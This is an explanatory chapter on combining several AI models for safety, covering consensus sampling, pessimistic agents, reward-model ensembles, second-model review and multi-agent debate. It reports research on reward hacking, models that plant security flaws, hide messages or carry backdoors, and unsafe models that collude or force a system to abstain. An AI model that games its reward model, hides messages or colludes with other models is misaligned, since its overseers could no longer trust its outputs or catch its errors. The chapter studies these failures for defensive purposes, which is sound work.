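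## Abstaining or choosing caution when models disagree

A majority vote answers nearly every question. A system can instead answer only when its members agree, so that it answers fewer questions but avoids some mistakes. The value of this tradeoff depends on why the members make mistakes.

In the earlier example, five models are each wrong on 10% of yes/no questions. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 0.86% of questions. A system that answers only when all five agree is wrong on 0.001%, but leaves 41% unanswered. If all five instead fail together on 5% of questions, the majority is wrong on 5.13%, and requiring unanimity lowers this only to 5.00% while leaving 22.5% unanswered. The error rate among the answers the system gives rises to about 6.5%, because the majority was right on nearly all the unanswered questions.

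Requiring unanimous approval before acting gives each member a veto, which reduces errors of commission but increases errors of omission. Suppose three members check payments, and each independently approves 10% of fraudulent ones and blocks 5% of legitimate ones. A majority vote lets through 2.8% of the fraudulent payments and blocks 0.7% of the legitimate ones. With a veto, only 0.1% of the fraudulent payments get through, but 14% of the legitimate ones are blocked.

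If members give scores instead of verdicts, the system can judge each option by its lowest score. Suppose three members score plan A at 9, 9 and 1, and plan B at 6, 6 and 5. Plan A has the higher average, but under this pessimistic rule the system chooses B. The rule always produces a choice, and it needs only one member to give a dangerous plan a low score. It offers no protection if every member overrates the same plan.

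### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) compares the probabilities that different models would write the same answer, since two models rarely produce the same long text word for word. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability that the model would write it. An answer that several models could easily have written is less likely to be the work of one bad model.

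Their main concern is a malicious member, such as a model that plants a security flaw in code or hides a message in an image. Inspecting the output may not reveal either. Ordinary combinations of models are vulnerable to such members. *Among Us* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that putting malicious models into four types of multi-model system reduced performance by about 7% on reasoning and 8% on safety.

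The designer of a consensus sampler with k members chooses s, the number of members assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of rounds. The designer doesn't need to know which members are safe. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Pick a member at random and have it write an answer, y.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k members would write y.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k, and return y with a probability equal to the result.
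4. If the system doesn't return y, start again. After R failed rounds, abstain.

If there are three members, s = 2, and the members give an ordinary answer probabilities of 1%, 2% and 3%, the two smallest average 1.5% and all three average 2%. The system therefore accepts the answer 1.5/2 = 75% of the time. If a malicious member writes an answer to which it gives a probability of 50%, while the others give it 0.01% each, the system accepts that answer only about 0.06% of the time.

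The proof of safety is short. The chance of drawing y in a given round is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability leaves g(y), the average of the s smallest. Let Z be the sum of g(y) over all possible answers, which is the chance that a round produces an answer. The system abstains if all R rounds fail, so

probability of abstaining = (1 − Z)^R.

The chance of returning a particular y within R rounds is at most R × g(y). Adding this up over all unsafe answers limits the system's total risk. For each answer, the average of the s smallest probabilities can't exceed the average over any fixed group of s members, including the s safest. Therefore

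risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest members.

This holds for any definition of "unsafe", and whatever the other members do.

Suppose one of three members always gives a harmful answer and each of the others does so 0.1% of the time. With s = 2 and R = 10, the risk is at most 1%, compared with about 33% for picking a member at random. The abstention rate depends on the overlap between the two safe members, which is calculated by taking the smaller of their two probabilities for each possible answer and adding these up. It ranges from 0 for models that never give the same answer to 1 for identical models. Z is at least half the overlap in this case, so if the overlap is 0.6, Z is at least 0.3 and the system abstains at most 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of the time.

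The risk also can't exceed the safe members' average risk divided by Z, however many rounds the system runs. In the example, this lowers the limit from 1% to 0.33%, which is still more than three times the risk of either safe member alone, so anyone who knew which members were safe could use one of them instead.

Kalai and colleagues argue that multiplying the risk is tolerable because a safe model should almost never do something like deliberately plant a flaw. The argument is weaker for ordinary mistakes. If the safe members give dangerous medical advice 5% of the time, the guarantee for ten rounds is only that the system does so at most 50% of the time, or 17% with the overlap above.

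### When the members hardly overlap

Small differences in style add up over a long text. Suppose two safe models each make 100 separate choices between two equally good wordings. One model picks the first wording 60% of the time, and the other model picks it 40% of the time. Their overlap is 0.8 for a single choice but about 0.04 for the whole text. With R = 10, a malicious third member that never writes ordinary answers could then make the system abstain about 80% of the time.

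Real models may do somewhat better, because a model that starts with one convention often keeps to it. But Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models can overlap very little. They expect the method to work better for short, tightly specified answers, such as chemical formulas, or for models trained to stay close to a common reference model.

The method also needs the probability that each member assigns to text another member wrote, which many commercial services don't provide. It can stop a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behavior) in one model, but it offers no protection against a flaw that all members share, such as a prompt that gets past the safety training of every model.

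Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts. One of the three sources hid a fictitious credit card number in its images, and consensus sampling never returned any of those images. It abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1 and on none with R = 4. But the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The test confirms that consensus sampling works when overlap is high, but it doesn't show whether different models overlap enough.

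Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, tried consensus sampling on text, using copies of one language model that had each been given different extra training. In one test, one copy had learned to begin almost every response with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests, because neither copy was likely to write what the other wrote.

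In a medical test, five of six copies had learned to give bad advice. With s = 1, the system answered 89 of 320 requests, and 2 of those answers were bad. In another test, only one of four copies had learned bad advice. Raising s from 1 to 3 increased the number of requests answered from 2 of 80 to 78 of 80, and one of the 78 answers was bad. But the three good copies had learned from the same data, so they probably overlapped more than independently developed models would.

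Narang and colleagues also tried requiring agreement on each token instead of on the whole answer. Their minimum rule gives each possible next token the lowest probability that any member assigns to it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. This system always answers. In the six-copy medical test, it gave 22 bad answers out of 320, not far below the 28 from a single model trained on all the data together.

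A variant of the rule keeps only the changes from the original model that all the copies share. It gave 5 bad answers, but the original model gave only 3 before the extra training, so the variant worked largely by reverting to a model that was already safe.

Requiring every member to agree also discards useful behavior that only some members have learned. When three of four copies had learned to end their answers with a joke, the minimum rule produced no jokes in 128 responses, while a rule that needed support from only three copies produced 104. But the three-copy rule also let through harmful behavior that several copies shared. It gave 1 bad answer out of 80 when one of the four copies had bad medical training, 13 when two did, and 36 when three did.

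### A version that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes *Reliable Consensus Sampling*, an algorithm that always returns an answer. It runs the same rounds as consensus sampling but stores each rejected answer with its acceptance probability. If every round fails, it shortlists up to s answers with the highest acceptance probabilities. It then adds up the k − s largest probabilities that members gave each shortlisted answer and returns the one with the highest total.

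The cost is a weaker guarantee. If ρ is the chance that an answer chosen in this way is unsafe, the limit on risk becomes

R × average risk of the s safest members + (1 − Z)^R × ρ.

In the three-member example, the limit could rise from 1% to 3.8%. With the long texts above, the extra term could reach 80%. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* treats this term as negligible because it shrinks as R grows. But raising R also raises the first term, and the extra term shrinks slowly when members hardly overlap.

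The paper compares the two algorithms in simulations with probabilities based on the outputs of real models. The "safe rate" is the share of requests that end with an answer from a safe model, so an abstention lowers it as much as an answer from an unsafe model. The table lists these two outcomes separately.

| Outcome per request | Consensus sampling | Reliable version | Consensus sampling, unsafe models collude | Reliable version, unsafe models collude |
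|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from a safe model | 20.4% | 82.9% | 1.5% | 67.9% |
| Answer from an unsafe model | 7.8% | 17.1% | 15.6% | 32.1% |
| Abstention | 71.8% | 0% | 83.0% | 0% |

The reliable version returns about twice as many answers from unsafe models per request, but these make up a smaller share of the answers users receive (17% compared with 28%, or 32% compared with 91% under collusion). None of these figures is a rate of severe errors, because an unsafe model can also give a harmless answer.

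### Pessimistic agents and their mentors

An agent that learns from rewards normally has to try unfamiliar actions to find out what they do, and one of them could be catastrophic. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that avoids this risk. Its ensemble consists of world-models, which are hypotheses about how actions lead to observations and rewards.

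The agent assigns each world-model a probability and updates it with experience. At each step, it selects world-models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 99%. It then scores each plan by its expected reward under whichever of those world-models is worst for that plan, and chooses the plan with the highest score.

The agent can also let a mentor, a person or a trusted program, choose the next action. It may do so when a guess drawn from its beliefs suggests that the mentor would earn clearly more than the agent would in its own worst case. If every plan has a worst-case value of zero, the agent always defers to the mentor.

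The main theorem concerns any event E that has not yet happened. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w),

the agent never causes E for the first time by an action of its own. Here w is the probability that the agent initially gives the true world-model. The constant c compares this with the initial probability of a "doom" model, which matches the true world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

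Until E happens, the true model and the doom model make identical predictions, so no evidence can change their relative probability. If β is close enough to 1, the agent keeps considering the doom model. Any plan that would immediately cause E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers to the mentor.

Nobody has to define the catastrophe in advance, but the required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 1% and c is 0.1%, β must be 0.9999999 to guarantee a 99% chance of avoiding E.

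The theorem assumes that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, that E is simple enough for one of them to detect, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The mentor can still cause E, so people have to trust the mentor not to. Because the theorem covers any new event, the agent also tends to avoid causing beneficial ones.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the chance that it asks for help falls toward zero. They can't say how long either takes, and the calculations are impractical except for very simple sets of world-models.

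The theorem works because the ensemble is so large that some member always predicts disaster. Researchers who applied similar rules to reward models found that an ensemble of five neural networks may have no such member.

### Reward-model ensembles

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would probably like them. The language model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so its scores rise while its answers get worse. This is called reward hacking or overoptimization. An ensemble of reward models should help if the rest don't overrate the same answers that one does.

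In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They tried three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgment to provide the "true" score.

The first experiment used the ensembles to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers from a language model. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization, while averaging did when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In the second experiment, which trained the language model against the ensemble, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model eliminated it. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and performance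 suffered.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion, mostly using real human preferences. They compared ensembles whose members differed from the start of training with ones whose members differed only in the final stage. In a summarization test, they used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, then compared the picks with the language model's ordinary output. The picks won 90% of comparisons with the more diverse ensemble, 87.3% with the less diverse one and 85.3% with a single reward model. Using the lowest score in the ensemble generally did worse than other ways of combining the members' scores.

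Members of even the more diverse ensembles shared some errors. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five forms of reward hacking that every member rewarded. In one, the share of an assistant's answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. In another, summaries doubled in length. Training for factual accuracy had the opposite effect, producing short summaries that left out numbers. The language model was producing outputs unlike those the reward models had been trained on, and all the reward models overrated them, so even the lowest score in the ensemble was high.

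Later work reduced the computation that ensembles need. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), researchers have used one shared network with several output layers, or averaged the parameters of several reward models into one. Neither method addresses errors that all the members share.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that disagreement can't reveal errors shared by every model in an ensemble. Suppose five reward models all give an answer 8 out of 10. Its true quality might be 8, or it might be 3 with every model overrating it by 5. The scores would be the same, so finding the error takes outside evidence, such as an exact test of the answer. A separate AI judge may not be enough, because random errors in its ratings look just like errors shared by the ensemble.

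They also show how searching through more answers can exploit these errors. If a system chooses the highest-scoring of K answers, their limit on how much it overrates its choice on average grows with √(ln K), apart from a constant for each prompt. Going from 10 answers to 10,000 doubles that limit. As with voting, adding members doesn't remove the shared errors.

### When abstaining is dangerous

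Abstaining is safe only if little harm occurs before someone else acts. A clinic can usually wait for a doctor to review a routine scan, but the same delay could cause permanent damage if the scan suggests a stroke. In Wu and colleagues' medical cases, doing nothing was sometimes a severe error.

When a self-driving car's models disagree, there may be no time to hand control to the driver. At 30 metres per second, the car covers 300 metres if the driver takes ten seconds to regain control, and stopping in a fast lane can also cause a crash. During a cyberattack, an ensemble that can't agree whether to disconnect a compromised server leaves the attacker connected.

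The designer has to decide what an ensemble does by default when its members disagree. If missing an attack is worse than a false alarm, any one member should be able to trigger the response. Suppose three members each independently miss 10% of attacks and raise a false alarm on 5% of harmless events. Under this rule, the ensemble misses only 0.1% of attacks but raises false alarms on 14% of harmless events. If the response is to shut down a hospital network, those false alarms could do more damage than the attacks.

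Requiring agreement also gives attackers a way to disable a system. In consensus sampling, the setting s = 1 best prevents harmful answers but is also the easiest to shut down. Kalai and colleagues note that an adversary can force the system to abstain at this setting.

When a system hands cases to a person, the comparison should include that person's errors. Suppose a majority vote answers 1,000 medical cases and makes 20 severe errors. A stricter rule answers 750 of them with 8 severe errors and hands the other 250 to a doctor. The stricter rule leads to fewer severe errors overall only if fewer than 12 of those 250 cases, or 4.8%, end in one. The doctor's usual error rate may be a poor guide to that figure, because the cases on which models disagree are probably harder than average. The comparison should also include delays. If the doctor receives 250 cases a day and can review only 100,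 the backlog grows by 150 a day.

The best member should also be allowed to hand over the 250 cases it is least sure about. If it makes only 6 severe errors on the rest, the ensemble has to offset its additional severe errors with better outcomes on the cases that the ensemble hands over.

Which consensus sampler is better also depends on how much harm an abstention does. In the simulations without collusion, for every 100 requests, the reliable version returned 9.3 more answers from unsafe models and abstained 71.8 fewer times. It is the better choice if an abstention does more than about 13% as much harm as an answer from an unsafe model. With collusion, the threshold is about 20%.

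## Review by a second model

In sequential review, one model drafts an answer and another revises it. In a vote, the models answer separately, and the system returns an answer that at least one of them gave. A vote's error rate therefore can't fall below the all-wrong rate, which is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Review could go below that rate because the reviewer can write an answer that neither model would have given alone.

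Review has the greatest advantage over voting when the errors are omissions. Suppose three models each write a treatment plan, and each plan leaves out a different critical test. A vote selects one of the plans without adding the test it lacks, while a reviewer can add that test and keep the rest of the plan.

A reviewer that has seen the draft doesn't give an independent opinion. It may accept a mistake that it wouldn't have made itself, or replace a sound answer with a bad one. It may also have the same blind spots as the drafter, as Kohli's nine judges often did.

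Suppose a share d of drafts contain a severe error. The reviewer repairs a share f of those and spoils a share b of the rest. After review, the severe error rate is

d(1 − f) + (1 − d)b.

A reviewer that reduces severe errors for a weak model can increase them for a stronger one, because the stronger model produces fewer bad drafts to repair and more good drafts to spoil. If the reviewer repairs half of the bad drafts and introduces severe errors into 2% of the good ones, it lowers the rate of severe errors from 10% to 6.8%. If the model writing the drafts makes severe errors in only 3% of cases, the same reviewer raises the rate to 3.4%.

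### How NOHARM rates medical advice

The most direct evidence on how review affects severe errors comes from NOHARM, a medical benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in 2026. Its 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, are based on written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists in 2023 and 2024. The researchers altered details that could identify a patient. Eight language models then proposed 17,278 good and bad actions for the cases, and the researchers merged similar ones, leaving 4,249.

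Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each option without seeing one another's ratings. Their nine-point scale combines an established measure of whether an action's benefits outweigh its harms with the World Health Organization's definitions of harm severity. For appropriate and inappropriate actions, the three ratings were within two points of one another 95.5% of the time.

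A language model then checks each written answer against the list of options. It agreed closely with physicians who did the same job, but it often counts an action as omitted if the answer only implies it. A reviewer can therefore raise the score by spelling out steps that a doctor would have taken anyway. The list may also lack a needed action because none of the eight models proposed it, and leaving out that action would not lower the score.

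Most severe errors in the 2025 version were omissions, so a reviewer that only deletes risky advice would leave most of them in place. It could also add more by deleting advice the patient needs.

### The 2025 team experiment

In the 2025 version, Wu and colleagues used one model as an adviser and one or two others as reviewers. They rated each team's diversity from 1 to 3, and the more diverse teams scored higher on Safety, the benchmark's severity-weighted score. The top teams of three agents scored 8.0 points higher than the top solo models (95% interval 4.0 to 12.1).

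A reviewer could raise the average score by 8 points without removing any severe errors, so this result doesn't mean that severe harm fell by 8 percentage points. Under the scoring rule described earlier, each case starts with a full score and loses more for worse errors. With the illustrative weights of 1, 3 and 9, a reviewer could gain 8 points by removing a moderate error from 24 of 100 cases or a severe error from 8, if those cases had no other errors.

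The comparison also used the top five systems of each type, which favors the type with more candidates. Suppose researchers test 30 single models and 300 teams, all equally good, and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 3 points. If these errors are independent, the top five teams will score about 3 points higher than the top five single models. Scores on the same cases tend to be correlated, which would shrink this advantage, but an ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for what remains.

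Two other features of the experiment make the gain hard to attribute to diversity. The reviewers were instructed to avoid harm, so part of the gain may come from that instruction, which a developer could also give to a single model. The best team also included a medical retrieval system, which looks up clinical sources before it answers. In the radiology tests by Wind and colleagues, retrieved passages removed more high-risk errors than voting did, so a retrieval system might help just as much on its own.

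Some teams used the same model three times, which gave them two rounds of review without any diversity. Mixed teams had the same number of steps, so if the mixed teams do better, extra review can't be the whole explanation.

But mixing models also changes how good the team's members are. Suppose model A is mediocre and model B is excellent. A team of A, B and A will probably beat three copies of A even if both models make exactly the same kinds of mistakes, because B is better at catching them. To isolate the effect of diversity, a study has to compare each mixed team with three copies of its strongest member. The 8.0-point figure comes from comparing teams with solo models, so it also includes any benefit from a second and third look.

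### What changed in the 2026 revision

Wu and colleagues tested newer models in 2026 and added ten variants of each case, changed in ways that shouldn't affect the right advice. In the revision, the worst of 28 models gave advice that could cause severe harm in 22.6% of cases. Doing nothing was still more harmful than any of the models. Omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors.

The main score changed too. Recall falls when an answer leaves out needed actions, and precision falls when it recommends harmful ones. Moderate errors count 8 times as much as mild ones, and severe errors 24 times as much. The score, called severity-weighted F1, is

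F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An answer with 90% precision and 60% recall scores 72%, which is below their average of 75%. Longer answers tend to have higher recall because they mention more actions, so the researchers subtract a penalty for length. Without this penalty, a reviewer could raise the scores of most drafts by making them longer.

The new team experiment combined three frontier models in three ways. A model could revise its own answer, revise another model's answer, or merge answers that several models had written separately. Each later model saw everything the earlier ones had read and written. The researchers compared each team with its best member.

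Adding models did not reliably improve the score. Teams gained significantly only when a strong model produced the final answer. In the three highest-scoring teams, that model was GPT-5.5, the best of the three models. Teams that ended with GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.5 alone on the weighted score and had a significantly lower rate of severe errors.

That is stronger evidence than the 2025 comparison, because it includes the severe error rate itself and a direct comparison with the best member. On RadSaFE-200, by contrast, voting seldom beat the best member. The gain could still be exaggerated, because the three teams pooled for the comparison with GPT-5.5 were chosen because they scored highest on the same cases.

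The order probably matters because the last model determines what stays in the answer. A strong model can take a useful suggestion from a weaker model's draft and ignore the rest. A weak model in the last position can discard good advice from a stronger one, which loses part of the strong model's answer despite the expense of running it.

Review by a different model also beat self-review, by 2.6 points in the pooled results. Self-review already includes a second look, so this figure is closer to the value of diversity than the 8.0 points from 2025, although the two scores are on different scales. Wu and colleagues suggest that models from different companies make partly uncorrelated errors, which review can catch. Differences in ability could also contribute, because having a strong model review a weak model's draft, instead of the weak model itself, raises the average whether or not their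 errors overlap. Keeping GPT-5.5 as the reviewer and changing only the model that writes the draft would remove this problem.

### Physicians who consult a model

A person can also decide what to keep. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six NOHARM cases. They handled two cases without AI, two with a chat interface to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including commercial medical AI tools. The order varied between physicians.

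The physicians scored significantly higher on severity-weighted F1 in both conditions that allowed AI, but the improvement was small compared with the gap between unaided physicians and the best models. When physicians used the supplied assistant, they typically sent it one message, and sending more didn't predict a better plan.

The transcripts show that physicians often left GPT-5.4's appropriate suggestions out of their plans, which lost much of the potential benefit. If they had added every recommendation it gave them, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4's recommendations alone, so the physicians and GPT-5.4 had each caught things that the other missed. However, this is a calculation after the fact, using a score that mostly penalises omissions. A doctor who accepted every suggestion in practice would also accept the harmful ones.

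The physicians who chose to use AI did much better than those who didn't. This comparison is weaker than the randomised one because skill or the difficulty of the case may have influenced the choice. Still, the study is a warning for systems that pass a disagreement to a person, because the right advice may be on the screen and not affect the patient's care.

### Repairs and new bugs in code

Medical studies that score only the final plan don't show how often a reviewer spoils a good draft. Programs are easier to check, because a draft and its revision can both go through the same tests. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared drafts and revisions this way on 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs, then reviewed their own drafts and each other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but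 couldn't run the code, and had to return a complete program.

| Writer | Reviewer | Drafts that passed | Passed after review | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |

Whether review by a different model helped depended on which model did the reviewing. Claude's review of GPT-5.5's drafts raised the pass rate from 72% to 90%, and Claude repaired more of them than GPT-5.5 did when reviewing its own work. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, the result was worse than Claude alone. GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's 106 working programs and repaired only 3 of the 10 that failed. GPT-5.5's review was also significantly worse than Claude's review of its own drafts.

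The difference in ability between the two models explains this better than the difference in their mistakes. No reviewed system passed more problems than Claude working alone. The best mixed pair passed two fewer and cost about twice as much per problem ($0.44 against $0.23).

By the formula for review, a model that repairs 30% of failing drafts and breaks about 12% of working ones, as GPT-5.5 did, helps only when more than about 29% of the drafts fail. Only 9% of Claude's drafts failed. The threshold is rough because the 30% comes from just ten failing programs, but GPT-5.5 broke 13 working programs, so it would have broken more than it repaired even if it had repaired all ten.

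Some of the repairs didn't involve the program's logic. In one case, Claude removed formatting marks that had stopped the testing software from reading a GPT-5.5 draft, which a simple script could have done. In one harmful review, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for finding a moving median with one that failed. Xiang and colleagues got the impression from a sample of cases that GPT-5.5 tended to start over when unsure, while Claude tended to fix one detail and keep the rest, but they didn't count how often this happened.

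The design may have encouraged such rewrites, because every reviewer had to submit a program even if it had no objection. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to decide first whether to intervene. Letting it run tests would probably help too. However, failing a contest problem is not a severe error, and the scoring tests don't distinguish harmless slips from dangerous bugs.

### Finding planted errors

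A reviewer can instead list suspected mistakes without changing the draft, so it can't directly spoil a good answer. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude also planted five errors in each piece, and 30 of the 150 errors were critical.

One Claude review in a fresh session found 56 of the errors, and one GPT-5.4 review found 64. Together they found 85, or 57%, while two Claude reviews found 64, or 43%. The gain of 14 percentage points has a 95% interval of 7 to 22.

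The two models still missed many of the same errors. If they had missed errors independently, the pair would have found about 96. Both missed 65, so a person who relied on the two reviews would have left more than two fifths of the planted errors in place.

Adding a review by a different model was also not clearly better than having the stronger model review twice. On the 29 pieces with complete data, Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 82 of 145 errors, while two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, scored no better than Claude in a fresh session, even though it came from a different developer.

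These comparisons depend on a program that matched each reported problem to the planted errors by location and keywords. It may have undercounted the errors Claude found, because the answer key was in Korean and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English. Claude's results also varied widely. It found 56, 37 and 29 errors in three runs. Across the available runs, the mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30% to 43%.

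Claude scored significantly worse when it reviewed its work a second time in the same conversation than when it reviewed the work once in a fresh session. About a fifth of the problems it reported in the same conversation matched a planted error, compared with almost a third in the fresh session. Self-review in one long conversation is therefore a poor baseline for judging diversity, since starting a new session is easy and may remove part of the gap between self-review and review by a different model.

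The reviewers from other developers raised 1,995 objections that matched no planted error, nearly four per review. Some may have identified real defects that Claude had introduced by accident. But Song classified 187 as cases where the reviewer relied on its own faulty or outdated knowledge, and in 136 of those the reviewer treated a tool or feature as nonexistent. Song classified the objections by keyword, and nobody checked the results by hand.

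Reviewers' severity ratings are a weak guide to which objections to check first. The outside reviewers labelled 70% of their correct findings major or critical, but also 55% of the objections that matched no planted error. A system that automatically applies every correction labelled major or critical will therefore change many passages that had no planted error, while one that sends those corrections to a person will leave that person checking most of the objections.

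## Debate among models

In a debate, every member reviews every other member's answer, whereas in sequential review only the reviewer checks the drafter's work. The members first answer a question separately. Each one then reads the others' answers and reasons and updates its own answer. They repeat this for a fixed number of rounds, often two or three. At the end, the system takes a majority vote, or a judge model reads the discussion and decides.

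Du, Li and colleagues introduced this procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). On six tasks involving reasoning and factual knowledge, it outperformed both a single model that reasoned step by step and one that reflected on its own answer. The debates also produced fewer false facts of the kind that the models were unsure about. Researchers hoped that models would expose one another's mistakes and settle on the best-supported answer, as people do in a good discussion.

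Comparing a debate with a single answer can't show whether the discussion helped, because a debate begins with several separate answers, and a vote on those answers might do just as well.

### What discussion adds to a vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separates the effect of voting from the effect of debate by comparing a vote on the members' first answers with a vote after the debate. It also presents a mathematical model of why the second vote might be no better.

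In the model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer, and it gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, including itself. Suppose an agent's weights add up to S, and a share p of that is on the correct answer. It then sees n answers, each correct with average probability p. The expected share on the correct answer after the update is

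(pS + np) / (S + n) = p.

The average belief in the correct answer therefore stays the same, however long the debate lasts. Models move toward the correct answer in some debates and away from it in others, and these shifts cancel out. Mathematicians call this kind of process a martingale.

Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. If four of them answer correctly in the first round, every agent's weights become 7 and 3, so each is right 70% of the time in the next round. If only two answer correctly, the weights become 5 and 5, and each is right 50% of the time. On average, each agent is still right 60% of the time in the next round. But the accuracy of a majority vote falls from 68.3% to 66.7%, because all five agents have updated on the same first-round answers. The chance that all five are wrong together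 rises from 1.0% to 1.9%.

The theorem assumes that an agent's peers are, on average, as likely to be right as the agent. If they aren't, an agent should improve among stronger peers and get worse among weaker ones. The model also assumes that agents only count answers, so a sound argument has no more effect than a bad one. Anyone who expects debate to work would reject that assumption, so experiments are needed to settle the question.

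Choi and colleagues ran debates among five copies of a small model on seven tests, with three patterns of communication and two, three or five rounds. The average accuracy of the individual agents barely changed from round to round, as the theorem predicts. The table shows average accuracy over the seven tests.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Best of the nine debate designs | 73.8% | 69.9% |
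| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting accounts for most of the improvement over a single answer, but its lead over debate is less solid than it looks in the table. For Qwen, the lead comes entirely from one arithmetic test, on which voting scored 99% and the best debate design scored 76%. On the other six tests, both score about 73%. For Llama, voting still leads by about 2 points without the arithmetic test.

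Choi and colleagues also tried a rule that an agent keeps its answer whenever it matches the previous round's majority. This raised the accuracy of Qwen's debates to about 76%, still slightly below the plain vote. When they used the answer key to lock in each correct answer as soon as an agent gave it, accuracy rose above 80%. No real system could do this, and the lock also preserves lucky guesses, but the result suggests that ordinary debates lose many correct answers that agents give along the way.

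### Equal budgets and mixed models

Debate uses several times as many model calls as a single answer, so a fair test gives both methods a similar number of calls. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models, for 36 comparisons per method. Most of the debates used about six model calls per question.

No debate method beat a single step-by-step answer in more than 20% of its comparisons, even though that answer took only one model call. Self-consistency, which takes a vote over repeated answers from one model, did better still. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored higher than Du and colleagues' procedure on six of the seven tests where it could be used. Looking at individual questions, Zhang and colleagues found that the debate methods that corrected many wrong answers also made many right ones wrong, while the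 more cautious methods did little of either.

All of these debates used copies of one model. Zhang and colleagues then had each agent use either GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B, chosen at random for each response. With Du and colleagues' procedure, the mixed debates averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% when every agent used GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% when every agent used Llama. Zhang and colleagues conclude that debates should combine different models.

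Mixing models clearly improved debate in that experiment. But GPT-4o-mini averaged 77.0% on the same benchmarks when it reasoned step by step and answered once, so the best mixed debate did no better than its best member working alone and used several times as much compute.

### How discussion spoils right answers

In a debate, unlike in a vote, a model that starts with the right answer may switch to a wrong one. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B (the weakest of these models). They compared each group's vote before and after two rounds of debate on three tests.

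Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. Many of the drops were small enough to be due to chance, but some were not. The accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28% on a general knowledge test. Six of the ten groups improved on school mathematics, where an agent can check an argument step by step.

More agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than the other way around. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when none of the others agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues told the agents that only correct answers would earn a reward, but this did not make switches from right to wrong less common.

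When models switch answers during a debate, separate votes can become shared errors. In a hypothetical case, three models answer 1,000 yes/no questions, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others.

| Before discussion | Questions |
|---|---|
| All three right | 512 |
| Two right | 384 |
| One right | 96 |
| None right | 8 |

Suppose three models vote on 1,000 questions. The majority answer is wrong on 104, but all three models agree on the wrong answer for only 8 of those. A system that answered only when all three agreed would answer 520 questions and make 8 errors. Now suppose the models discuss each question before voting, and any outnumbered model switches to the majority answer. The same system would then answer all 1,000 questions and make 104 errors. The discussion leaves the vote's accuracy unchanged, but disagreement can no longer be used to flag possible mistakes.

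Persuasion can make the vote less accurate. Suppose a lone dissenter wins over the other two models a quarter of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Dissenters then overturn 96 correct majorities and only 24 wrong ones, so errors rise from 104 to 176. To keep errors from rising, dissenters would have to be at least four times as persuasive when right as when wrong, because there are four times as many correct majorities to overturn.

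### Lost majorities and corrected ones

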